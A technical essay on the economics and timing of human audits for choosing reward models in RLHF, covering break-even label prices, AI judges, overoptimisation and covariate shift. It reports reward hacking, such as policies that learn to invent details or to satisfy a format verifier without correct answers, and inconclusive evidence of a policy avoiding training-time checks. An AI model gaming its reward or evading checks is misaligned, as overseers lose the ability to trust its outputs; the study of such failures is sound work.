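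An audit is most useful in a new domain. If a team that has only trained general chat policies starts training one for tax advice, the benchmark leader may have no real advantage, and the finalists could differ by several points. In this case, the audit breaks even at about $11 a label when r is only 0.3. After a minor update to a policy that the team has already audited, another audit adds only about 0.001 points if the team expects A to be 1.5 points better, give or take 1.

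Finalists with different lineages also differ a lot under PPO, but an ordinary audit may favour the wrong one, as might have happened with Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models. If so, r could be zero or negative, and following the audit could lead to a worse choice.

There is a cheaper remedy if the data behind a mismatched reward model are public. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of the best reward model on the benchmark instead of using that model itself. They used the same data, learning rate and number of epochs to train reward models on Llama 8B Instruct and on Tulu 8B SFT, the starting policy. The Tulu-based one led to a policy that scored about five points higher. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours per epoch, or about $190 at $3 an hour, which is less than the fixed cost of the audit in these examples.

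Best-of-N sampling involves no training run that an audit could save. An audit of each finalist's picks directly measures the quality of the outputs users will get, so r is close to 1. But the benchmark is also a better guide here, so the team starts with less doubt. If it expects A to be one point better, give or take one, even perfect information is worth only 0.08 points, or about $420. The audit still makes sense when a program can check the answers, because the labels then cost almost nothing.

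### Rare and expensive failures

The bell curve is a poor model when the main worry is a small chance of serious harm. Suppose the chosen finalist has a probability q of causing a failure that costs H, and that an audit catches such a failure with probability c. The audit also raises a false alarm about a sound finalist with probability a, at a cost of K in delay and extra work. Its value is

qcH − (1 − q)aK.

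With q = 2%, H = $500,000, c = 50%, a = 5% and K = $5,000, the audit is worth about $4,750. At that value, a 200-label audit with a fixed cost of $500 breaks even at $21 a label. Almost all the value comes from qcH, so halving the chance of catching the failure roughly halves the value.

How much harm a failure does depends on when the team would notice it without an audit. Lambert writes that a badly broken training job can lower scores on normally stable tests by 10 to 20 points. Routine testing would catch a drop that large before release, so the team would lose only the training run and some time. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, that loss is a few thousand dollars, so an audit to prevent it is hard to justify. But a policy that learns to invent details about things that don't exist could do well on ordinary tests and reach users.

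Catching such a failure depends more on the choice of prompts than on the number of labels. If one training prompt in a thousand triggers the behaviour, a random sample of 200 prompts has an 18% chance of including at least one. For safety-critical uses, the team should spend most of the budget on prompts written to provoke the failures it fears, and keep those results separate from the comparison of average accuracy.

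### When further annotation adds little

Research on related problems has also found that more human labels don't always help. In *RLTHF* (2025), which studied labels for training, an AI model labelled all the preference pairs, and people corrected the labels on 6% or 7% of them, chosen because those labels were likely to be wrong. Policies trained on the result beat those trained on entirely human labels. The value of human labels also varied with the task. Replacing all the AI labels with human ones raised the policy's win rate from 49.2% to 55.7% on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, but only from 59.2% to 60.2% on a summarisation dataset.

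These results don't show that an audit can correct only the suspicious labels, because an audit has to estimate a difference without bias, while a training set can benefit from any correction. Companies also seem to value human labels more than such studies suggest. Lambert notes that AI-generated preferences do about as well as human ones in academic work, but that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

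The closest work on break-even prices is *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* by Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), who compare two ways to estimate a language model's accuracy. In a direct audit, people check a sample of its answers. In a judge-assisted audit, people check only enough answers to measure an AI judge's error rates, and the estimate comes from the judge's verdicts, corrected for those errors.

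Let θ be the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If verdicts are free, the judge-assisted audit needs fewer human labels when

[θ√(t(1 − t)) + (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f))]² / (t − f)² < θ(1 − θ).

For a model that is right half the time and a judge that is 90% accurate on both correct and wrong answers, the left side is 0.14 and the right side is 0.25, so the judge reduces the number of human labels needed. If verdicts cost money, the judge saves money only when a human label costs more than 25 times as much as a verdict. A judge that is 75% accurate raises the left side to 0.75, so the judge-assisted audit needs three times as many human labels as a direct one. The required precision cancels out of the comparison, so a team can't make a poor judge worthwhile by accepting a rougher estimate.

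Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model and a judge on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings. In those six, it also saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 respectively, so at $1 a label the judge was worth using in only four of the 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, the judge did not reduce the number of labels needed in any pairing. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

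The paper doesn't consider whether to run an audit at all, and its setting also differs from a comparison of reward models. It estimates one model's accuracy on questions with known answers, assumes that human labels are free of errors, and leaves out the cost of finding enough correct and wrong answers to calibrate the judge. Its method also uses human labels only for that calibration. Prediction-powered inference would save up to 25% with the same 75% accurate judge, if the weight on the judge is well chosen. But with the judge at full weight, the cost formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that a judge whose verdicts cost a hundredth of a human label is worth using only if it agrees with people on more than about 75% of evenly split pairs.

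Extra labels can even make an estimate worse, as Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show. Off-policy evaluation uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a different way of deciding would have worked. Where the records contain few examples of a decision, someone can supply an educated guess, such as a doctor's opinion of what another treatment would have done. Ignoring links between decisions in the same situation, the first such guess helps only if

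ε² ≤ η[(n + 1)σ²/n − Δ].

Here ε is the guesser's average error, n the number of real outcomes on record, σ² their variance, Δ the extra variance of the guesses, and η the probability that the old way of deciding would have chosen something else. The more real outcomes are on record, the more accurate the guesses have to be.

Depending on these quantities, more guesses may always help, help up to a certain number, help only in a large batch, or never help. The paper's method for dividing a budget among guessers reduced the mean squared error by 21% in a simulated medical problem and by 11% in an educational one that used guesses from language models.

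These results don't carry over directly to audits. Xiang and colleagues study single decisions from a fixed list of options, not open-ended text, and aim for a precise estimate of one policy's value. In an audit, the team treats the labels as correct and only has to choose between finalists. Small audits can still be nearly worthless for a different reason, because they can't overturn a strong expectation. If the team expects A to be 2 points better, give or take 2, and r is 0.65, ten labels add about 0.0004 points and a hundred add 0.02, fifty times as much. When one finalist is a clear favourite, the team should pay for a reasonably large audit or none.

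### Refreshing the benchmark for each policy

The team could build a new benchmark for each new policy instead of auditing finalists. It would sample pairs of the policy's responses to its own prompts, label every pair, and test every candidate on the labelled pairs. An audit labels only the pairs on which the current finalists disagree.

In the earlier example with 620 pairs, auditing three finalists took 186 labels, so labelling the whole set takes more than three times as many. The extra labels become useful if the team keeps testing new reward models while the policy stays the same. Suppose each later round of audits has its own fixed cost of $500 and needs 100 labels that the team doesn't already have:

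| Rounds of testing for one policy | Audits, $1 labels | Refresh, $1 labels | Audits, $10 labels | Refresh, $10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $686 | $1,120 | $2,360 | $6,700 |
| 2 | $1,286 | $1,120 | $3,860 | $6,700 |
| 3 | $1,886 | $1,120 | $5,360 | $6,700 |
| 4 | $2,486 | $1,120 | $6,860 | $6,700 |

With cheap labels, the refresh costs less from the second round. With labels at $10, it takes four rounds.

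A refresh also replaces the public benchmark as the first screen, so it would keep a candidate that does badly on other models' responses but well on the policy's. With an audit, the public benchmark would eliminate that candidate first. Because people label every pair in a refresh, the team learns each candidate's overall accuracy as well as the differences between candidates.

An audit should use pairs of responses rather than the format of RewardBench 2, in which most prompts need one good response and three bad ones. Pairs are much easier to collect, and they show the mistakes the policy makes. A single policy rarely produces three suitable bad responses to one prompt. Malik and colleagues discarded more than a third of their roughly 3,000 initial prompts after checking. Recent language models handled most of the safety prompts correctly, so the researchers had to collect bad responses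 from a wide range of models, including some with deliberately weak safeguards, and from models they had tricked into misbehaving.

An AI judge makes a refresh far cheaper. Lambert puts an AI preference label at under one cent, so labelling all 620 pairs would cost less than $6.20. The team could then have people label a random sample of the pairs to correct for the judge's errors. This approach is most attractive when many candidates are close in price and availability and the team mainly wants to remove the weak ones.

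Neither a refresh nor an audit strengthens the link between accuracy and downstream quality. If r is low for the team's training method, a refresh with 620 labels is little better than an audit with 100 for choosing a reward model, and the money would be better put towards a second training run.

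## How long an audit stays valid once training begins

The labels from an audit stay correct, but during reinforcement learning the reward model has to score responses that differ from the audited ones. After a few hundred steps, the policy may write kinds of response that were rare or absent when the team sampled its pairs, and the audit contains no information about them. Best-of-N sampling mostly avoids this problem because it leaves the policy unchanged. An audit for best-of-N stays valid until the team replaces the policy, raises N a lot or changes the prompts.

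An old audit does harm only if it leads to choosing the wrong reward model. If every finalist loses five points of accuracy on the new responses, the ranking stays the same, but if one loses two points and another loses ten, the original ranking may be wrong.

### Quality and distance from the starting policy

In their 2022 study of overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues measured a policy's distance from its starting point as d = √KL. The reward model's own score rose roughly in proportion to d once the policy had moved far enough. The rise and fall of the gold score followed a different curve for each method:

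- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. In reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N.

In the reinforcement-learning runs, α was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, and only β differed. Two reward models can therefore look equally good early in training but lead to very different policies later. The table shows the gold score for two invented reward models, A (β = 0.3) and B (β = 0.4), both with α = 1.

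| KL divergence | Gold score with A | Gold score with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 2.46 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 0.79 |

A and B would tie in a trial run that stopped at a KL divergence of 1. At 100, B has lost more than half of its best gain, while A is close to its peak. The general shape is more useful than the exact numbers, because the formula is unreliable very near the start and Gao and colleagues fitted it to synthetic labels.

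### Covariate shift

Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a change in a model's inputs when the rule that gives the correct labels stays the same. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain overoptimisation in this way. Let L_π(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs written by the policy π. Suppose that θ₀ gives the lowest possible loss on pairs from the starting policy, and θ_π the lowest on pairs from the current one. Then, by definition,

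L_π(θ₀) ≥ L_π(θ_π).

The two sides are equal before training begins and usually differ afterwards. They differ because a reward model can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so it fits the responses that are common in its training data better and fits the others less well. More labels on the starting policy's responses can't remove this difference, because θ₀ is already the best result that unlimited labels of that kind could give.

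Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar responses. They trained a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training data, and called a response unsupported if this model gave any of its tokens almost no probability. They then paired responses from PPO training with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts, and judged the reward model's accuracy against a larger reward model. In three runs, the smaller model was 72% to 76% accurate on pairs with supported responses, but only 58% to 62% on pairs with unsupported ones.

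Unsupported responses became more common as training went on. Based on these figures, overall accuracy would fall from about 73% to 66% if their share rose from 10% to 60%. However, unsupported responses appeared mostly late in training, when the pairs may have been harder for other reasons, and this may explain some of the difference.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift without collecting new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs after giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to write. The weight of a pair is

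w = π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) / [π₀(y₁ | x) π₀(y₂ | x)].

They report better final policies than standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. A team could weight its old audit labels in the same way, but a small audit would soon have too few useful pairs. If the logarithm of the probability ratio for each response is normally distributed, n old labels are about as informative as ne^(−4K) new ones after the policy has moved a KL divergence of K. At K = 0.5, 200 old labels are equivalent to about 27 new ones, and at K = 1 to about 4. Flattening the weights reduces the noise but introduces bias. Once the policy has moved appreciably, the team needs new labels.

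New labels help, but they also go out of date as the policy trains. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting labels on the latest policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Even a reward model trained on the current policy's responses could therefore still be exploited to some extent by the end of the next training run. The policies had only 410 million parameters, and the labels came from a larger reward model.

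### Win rates at steps 79 and 158

Dai and colleagues also ran a test that used GPT-4o, instead of a larger reward model, in place of human judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model that was 83% accurate on held-out pairs, then used it to train one policy with each of three methods. The table gives each policy's win rate against the initial policy.

| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
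| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| PPO with lower values for unsupported tokens | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The reward model's score rose throughout training with all three methods. At step 79, the plain PPO policy was slightly better than the initial policy, and at step 158 it was worse. Dai and colleagues call this a severe decline, but the evidence for it is weak. Most of the reported percentages fit a test set of about 250 prompts, which would give each win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The step-158 policy still won 47.4% of direct comparisons with the step-79 policy.

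The experiment is still a useful warning about timing. Training the same starting policy with the same reward model produced a small gain or a small loss, depending on when training stopped. Neither the held-out accuracy nor the rising score indicated which it would be.

### Checks during training

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* describes an experiment on how often to check responses and which ones to check. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy for 600 steps with a Qwen-based reward model, checking some of the responses with the gold reward during training. They replaced the reward model's score for each checked response with its gold score, then subtracted a fine if the reward model had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance. For random checks, they kept the product of the checking rate and the size of the fine constant, so rarer checks carried larger fines.

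Two AI judges then compared each final policy with the starting policy on 300 prompts. The batch size and the number of steps determine the number of checks.

| Checks | Share of responses checked | Approximate number of checks | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 66.6% |
| Random, large fines | 2% | 6,100 | 67.2% |
| Random, medium fines | 5% | 15,400 | 70.9% |
| Random, small fines | 20% | 61,400 | 71.4% |
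| Targeted | 8.2% | 25,200 | 73.1% |
| Every response | 100% | 307,200 | 75.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that frequent, mild checks work better than rare, severe ones. They estimate a gain of 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. But almost all of the gain came from raising the frequency from 2% to 5%, and a further fourfold increase added only half a point. The rare checks may have failed partly because a few very large fines made the updates noisy.

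These checks differ from a repeat audit because they change the reward that the policy learns from. Even the 2% rate needed about 30 times as many checks as a 200-label audit, which is practical with a gold reward model but not with people. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many steps a team should leave between audits.

The targeted checks covered responses that the Qwen-based reward model scored much higher than a Llama-based one did. They raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand checks, compared with 0.28 for random checks at the 5% rate. A random sample of current responses is therefore a sensible starting point for a repeat audit, and the team can still limit labelling to the discordant pairs in it.

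Targeting also required more checks as the policy changed. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to select 5% of the starting policy's responses, but it selected 8.2% during training because the two reward models increasingly disagreed. There was also a slight excess of responses just below the threshold, as if the policy had learned to avoid the checks, but the evidence for this was inconclusive. Such avoidance is less of a worry in an ordinary audit because its results aren't used in the reward.

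### False alarms from falling accuracy

A team might repeat the audit at intervals and retrain the reward model if its accuracy falls. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this can go wrong for a verifier, a model that checks whether a response meets a requirement. The problem arises when the verifier checks only one of several requirements but the audit compares its scores with overall success.

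One of their examples uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A successful response had to give the right answer and put it in a box, and the verifier checked only for the box. Their measure of accuracy is the chance that the verifier scores a random success above a random failure. Let q be the share of failures that have a box but a wrong answer. The accuracy is then

(1 − q)A_own + qA_cross,

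where A_own is the accuracy when the failure has no box, and A_cross is the accuracy when it has one. A_cross should be about 50%, since a box verifier has no reason to prefer right answers to wrong ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a box | 42% | 98% |
| Failures with a box (q) | 16% | 96% |
| Accuracy when the failure has no box | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy when the failure has a box | 50.7% | 48.9% |
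| Accuracy in the audit | 91.9% | 50.6% |

The verifier detected missing boxes as well as before, but the policy had learned to draw the box. Almost all the remaining failures were wrong answers, which the verifier could not tell from right ones, so its measured accuracy fell to chance.

The same effect can put two verifiers in the wrong order. If A is better on failures of its own requirement by Δ_own, and B is better on the other failures by Δ_cross, the audit prefers B once q exceeds

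Δ_own / (Δ_own + Δ_cross).

In a test on engine designs, this threshold was 0.64 and q was 0.97. An imperfect verifier scored 53.2% in the audit and a perfect one scored 51.5%, because the imperfect verifier's scores also contained a little information about the other requirement.

Cieślak and Łubiński also tested what happens when a team acts on the alarm. Language models proposed ways to process heart recordings, and the verifier checked whether each proposal fitted the hardware limits. The rule was to retrain the verifier whenever its measured accuracy fell by at least 5 points. The alarm went off in all four settings, although the original verifier was still 100% accurate on the hardware check. Retraining on the current policy's outputs, with overall success as the label, cut accuracy on that check to 72%, and success in best-of-16 sampling fell from 53.0% to 49.1%. An alarm based only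 on accuracy on the hardware check, measured on a fixed reference set, never went off.

The remedy is to keep examples of the failures that the policy no longer makes. When the researchers retrained with labels for the verifier's own requirement and mixed in outputs from the original policy, accuracy stayed at 100%. Finding such failures after training can take a lot of labelling. In the GSM8K example, a team would need to label about 1,250 failed responses to find 50 without a box.

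The retraining experiment used one benchmark, small classifiers and a requirement that a program can check exactly. Cieślak and Łubiński didn't retrain a verifier as large as a language model or use a retrained one in reinforcement learning. The problem applies to separate reward models for safety, format or factual accuracy, and a team should audit each of these against its own requirements. It doesn't apply in this form to a reward model meant to judge overall quality.

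Rescoring the old pairs is pointless while the finalists stay fixed, because every score will be the same. It becomes useful once the team retrains a finalist, since it can show whether the model now misranks pairs it used to rank correctly.

### Triggers for a repeat audit

Auditing at regular intervals soon becomes expensive. At the prices used earlier, three 100-label audits cost $1,800, compared with about $2,400 for a second training run of an 8-billion-parameter policy. It is cheaper to monitor measurements that need no labels and pay for an audit when one changes.

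The simplest measure of how far the policy has moved is its KL divergence from the starting policy, which many training programs already record. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, this divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so checks at KL values of 4, 16 and 36 would be about evenly spaced in training steps. The right KL limit for an audit depends on the optimisation method, since reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation. It may depend less on the size of the policy. Quality peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so a team might find a limit with a small policy and use it for a larger one.

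A change in reward variance is another possible reason to repeat the audit. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt may become more alike in quality, which makes them harder to rank. For example, if true quality has a variance of 1 and the reward model's independent errors have a variance of 1/3, the reward model is 83% accurate. If the variance of true quality falls to 1/4 and the errors stay the same size, accuracy drops to 73% and the variance of the scores drops from 1.33 to 0.58. The team can measure the drop in score variance without labels if it samples responses to the same prompts each time. A rise in score variance is also worth investigating, because the policy may have found a type of response that the reward model scores unusually highly.

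The covariance between a behaviour and the reward, used earlier to forecast changes in behaviour, can also trigger a new audit. For two finalists, A and B, the team would track the covariance between, say, response length and B's score minus A's. If B favoured longer responses than A at the start but now favours shorter ones, the finalists no longer differ as they did when the team audited them. The sign can change by chance when the covariance is near zero, so both the initial and current values should be at least two standard errors from zero.

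A rule that counts only changes of sign would miss some important changes. In Wang and colleagues' study, the Llama-based reward model at first scored the Qwen policy's invented and honest answers equally, so the difference between them had no sign to change. By the end of training, invented answers scored about half a standard deviation lower. A large change in the size of the difference should therefore count as well, and the monitoring prompts have to include questions that bring out the behaviour.

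| Trigger | Needs new labels? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence passes a limit | No | Gao and colleagues related it to quality but didn't test it as a trigger |
| More responses contain unsupported tokens | No | Dai and colleagues saw a sharp rise during overoptimisation but didn't test it as a trigger |
| The finalists disagree more often | No | Wang and colleagues used disagreement to select responses, not to time audits |
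| Reward variance changes | No | None of the studies in this section tested it |
| A behaviour's covariance with reward changes sign | No | None of the studies in this section tested it |
| Measured accuracy falls | Yes | Cieślak and Łubiński tested it and got false alarms in all four settings |

So only one trigger in the table has been tested directly, and it misfired. The unsupported-token measure has good evidence behind it, but it requires the reward model's training data, which a team may not have for a public model.

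### KL penalties and short training runs

A team could avoid repeat audits by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the strength of the penalty. A policy that stayed short of the distance at which the gold score peaked was therefore safe whatever the penalty's strength. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs from the starting policy gave similar results in best-of-1,000 sampling, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. A first audit can therefore remain informative under fairly strong selection.

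Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty in their main runs, and average quality levelled off instead of collapsing. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat. By their measure, quality fell after the peak by 0.067 standard deviations with a weaker penalty and by at most 0.007 with stronger ones, though the comparison used few runs.

The same study supports stopping early. At step 50 of that run, only 7% of the gain in the reward model's score lacked a matching gain in quality, compared with 39% by step 600. But stopping at step 50 would have missed the real improvement that came later.

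A policy's distance from its starting point is an imperfect guide to whether the reward model is still reliable. Dai and colleagues found that PPO with a KL penalty could overoptimise at smaller distances, while their own method, which discouraged unsupported tokens, kept improving at larger ones. A short move can lead a policy to responses that the reward model scores badly, even though a much longer move in another direction might not.

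A policy's behaviour can also change in harmful ways while its average quality stays stable. The policies that learned to invent details or avoid factual questions were all trained with the KL penalty. After a short run with a strong penalty, a team can reasonably rely on its first audit for average quality and, before release, label a small number of new responses to questions that expose these behaviours.
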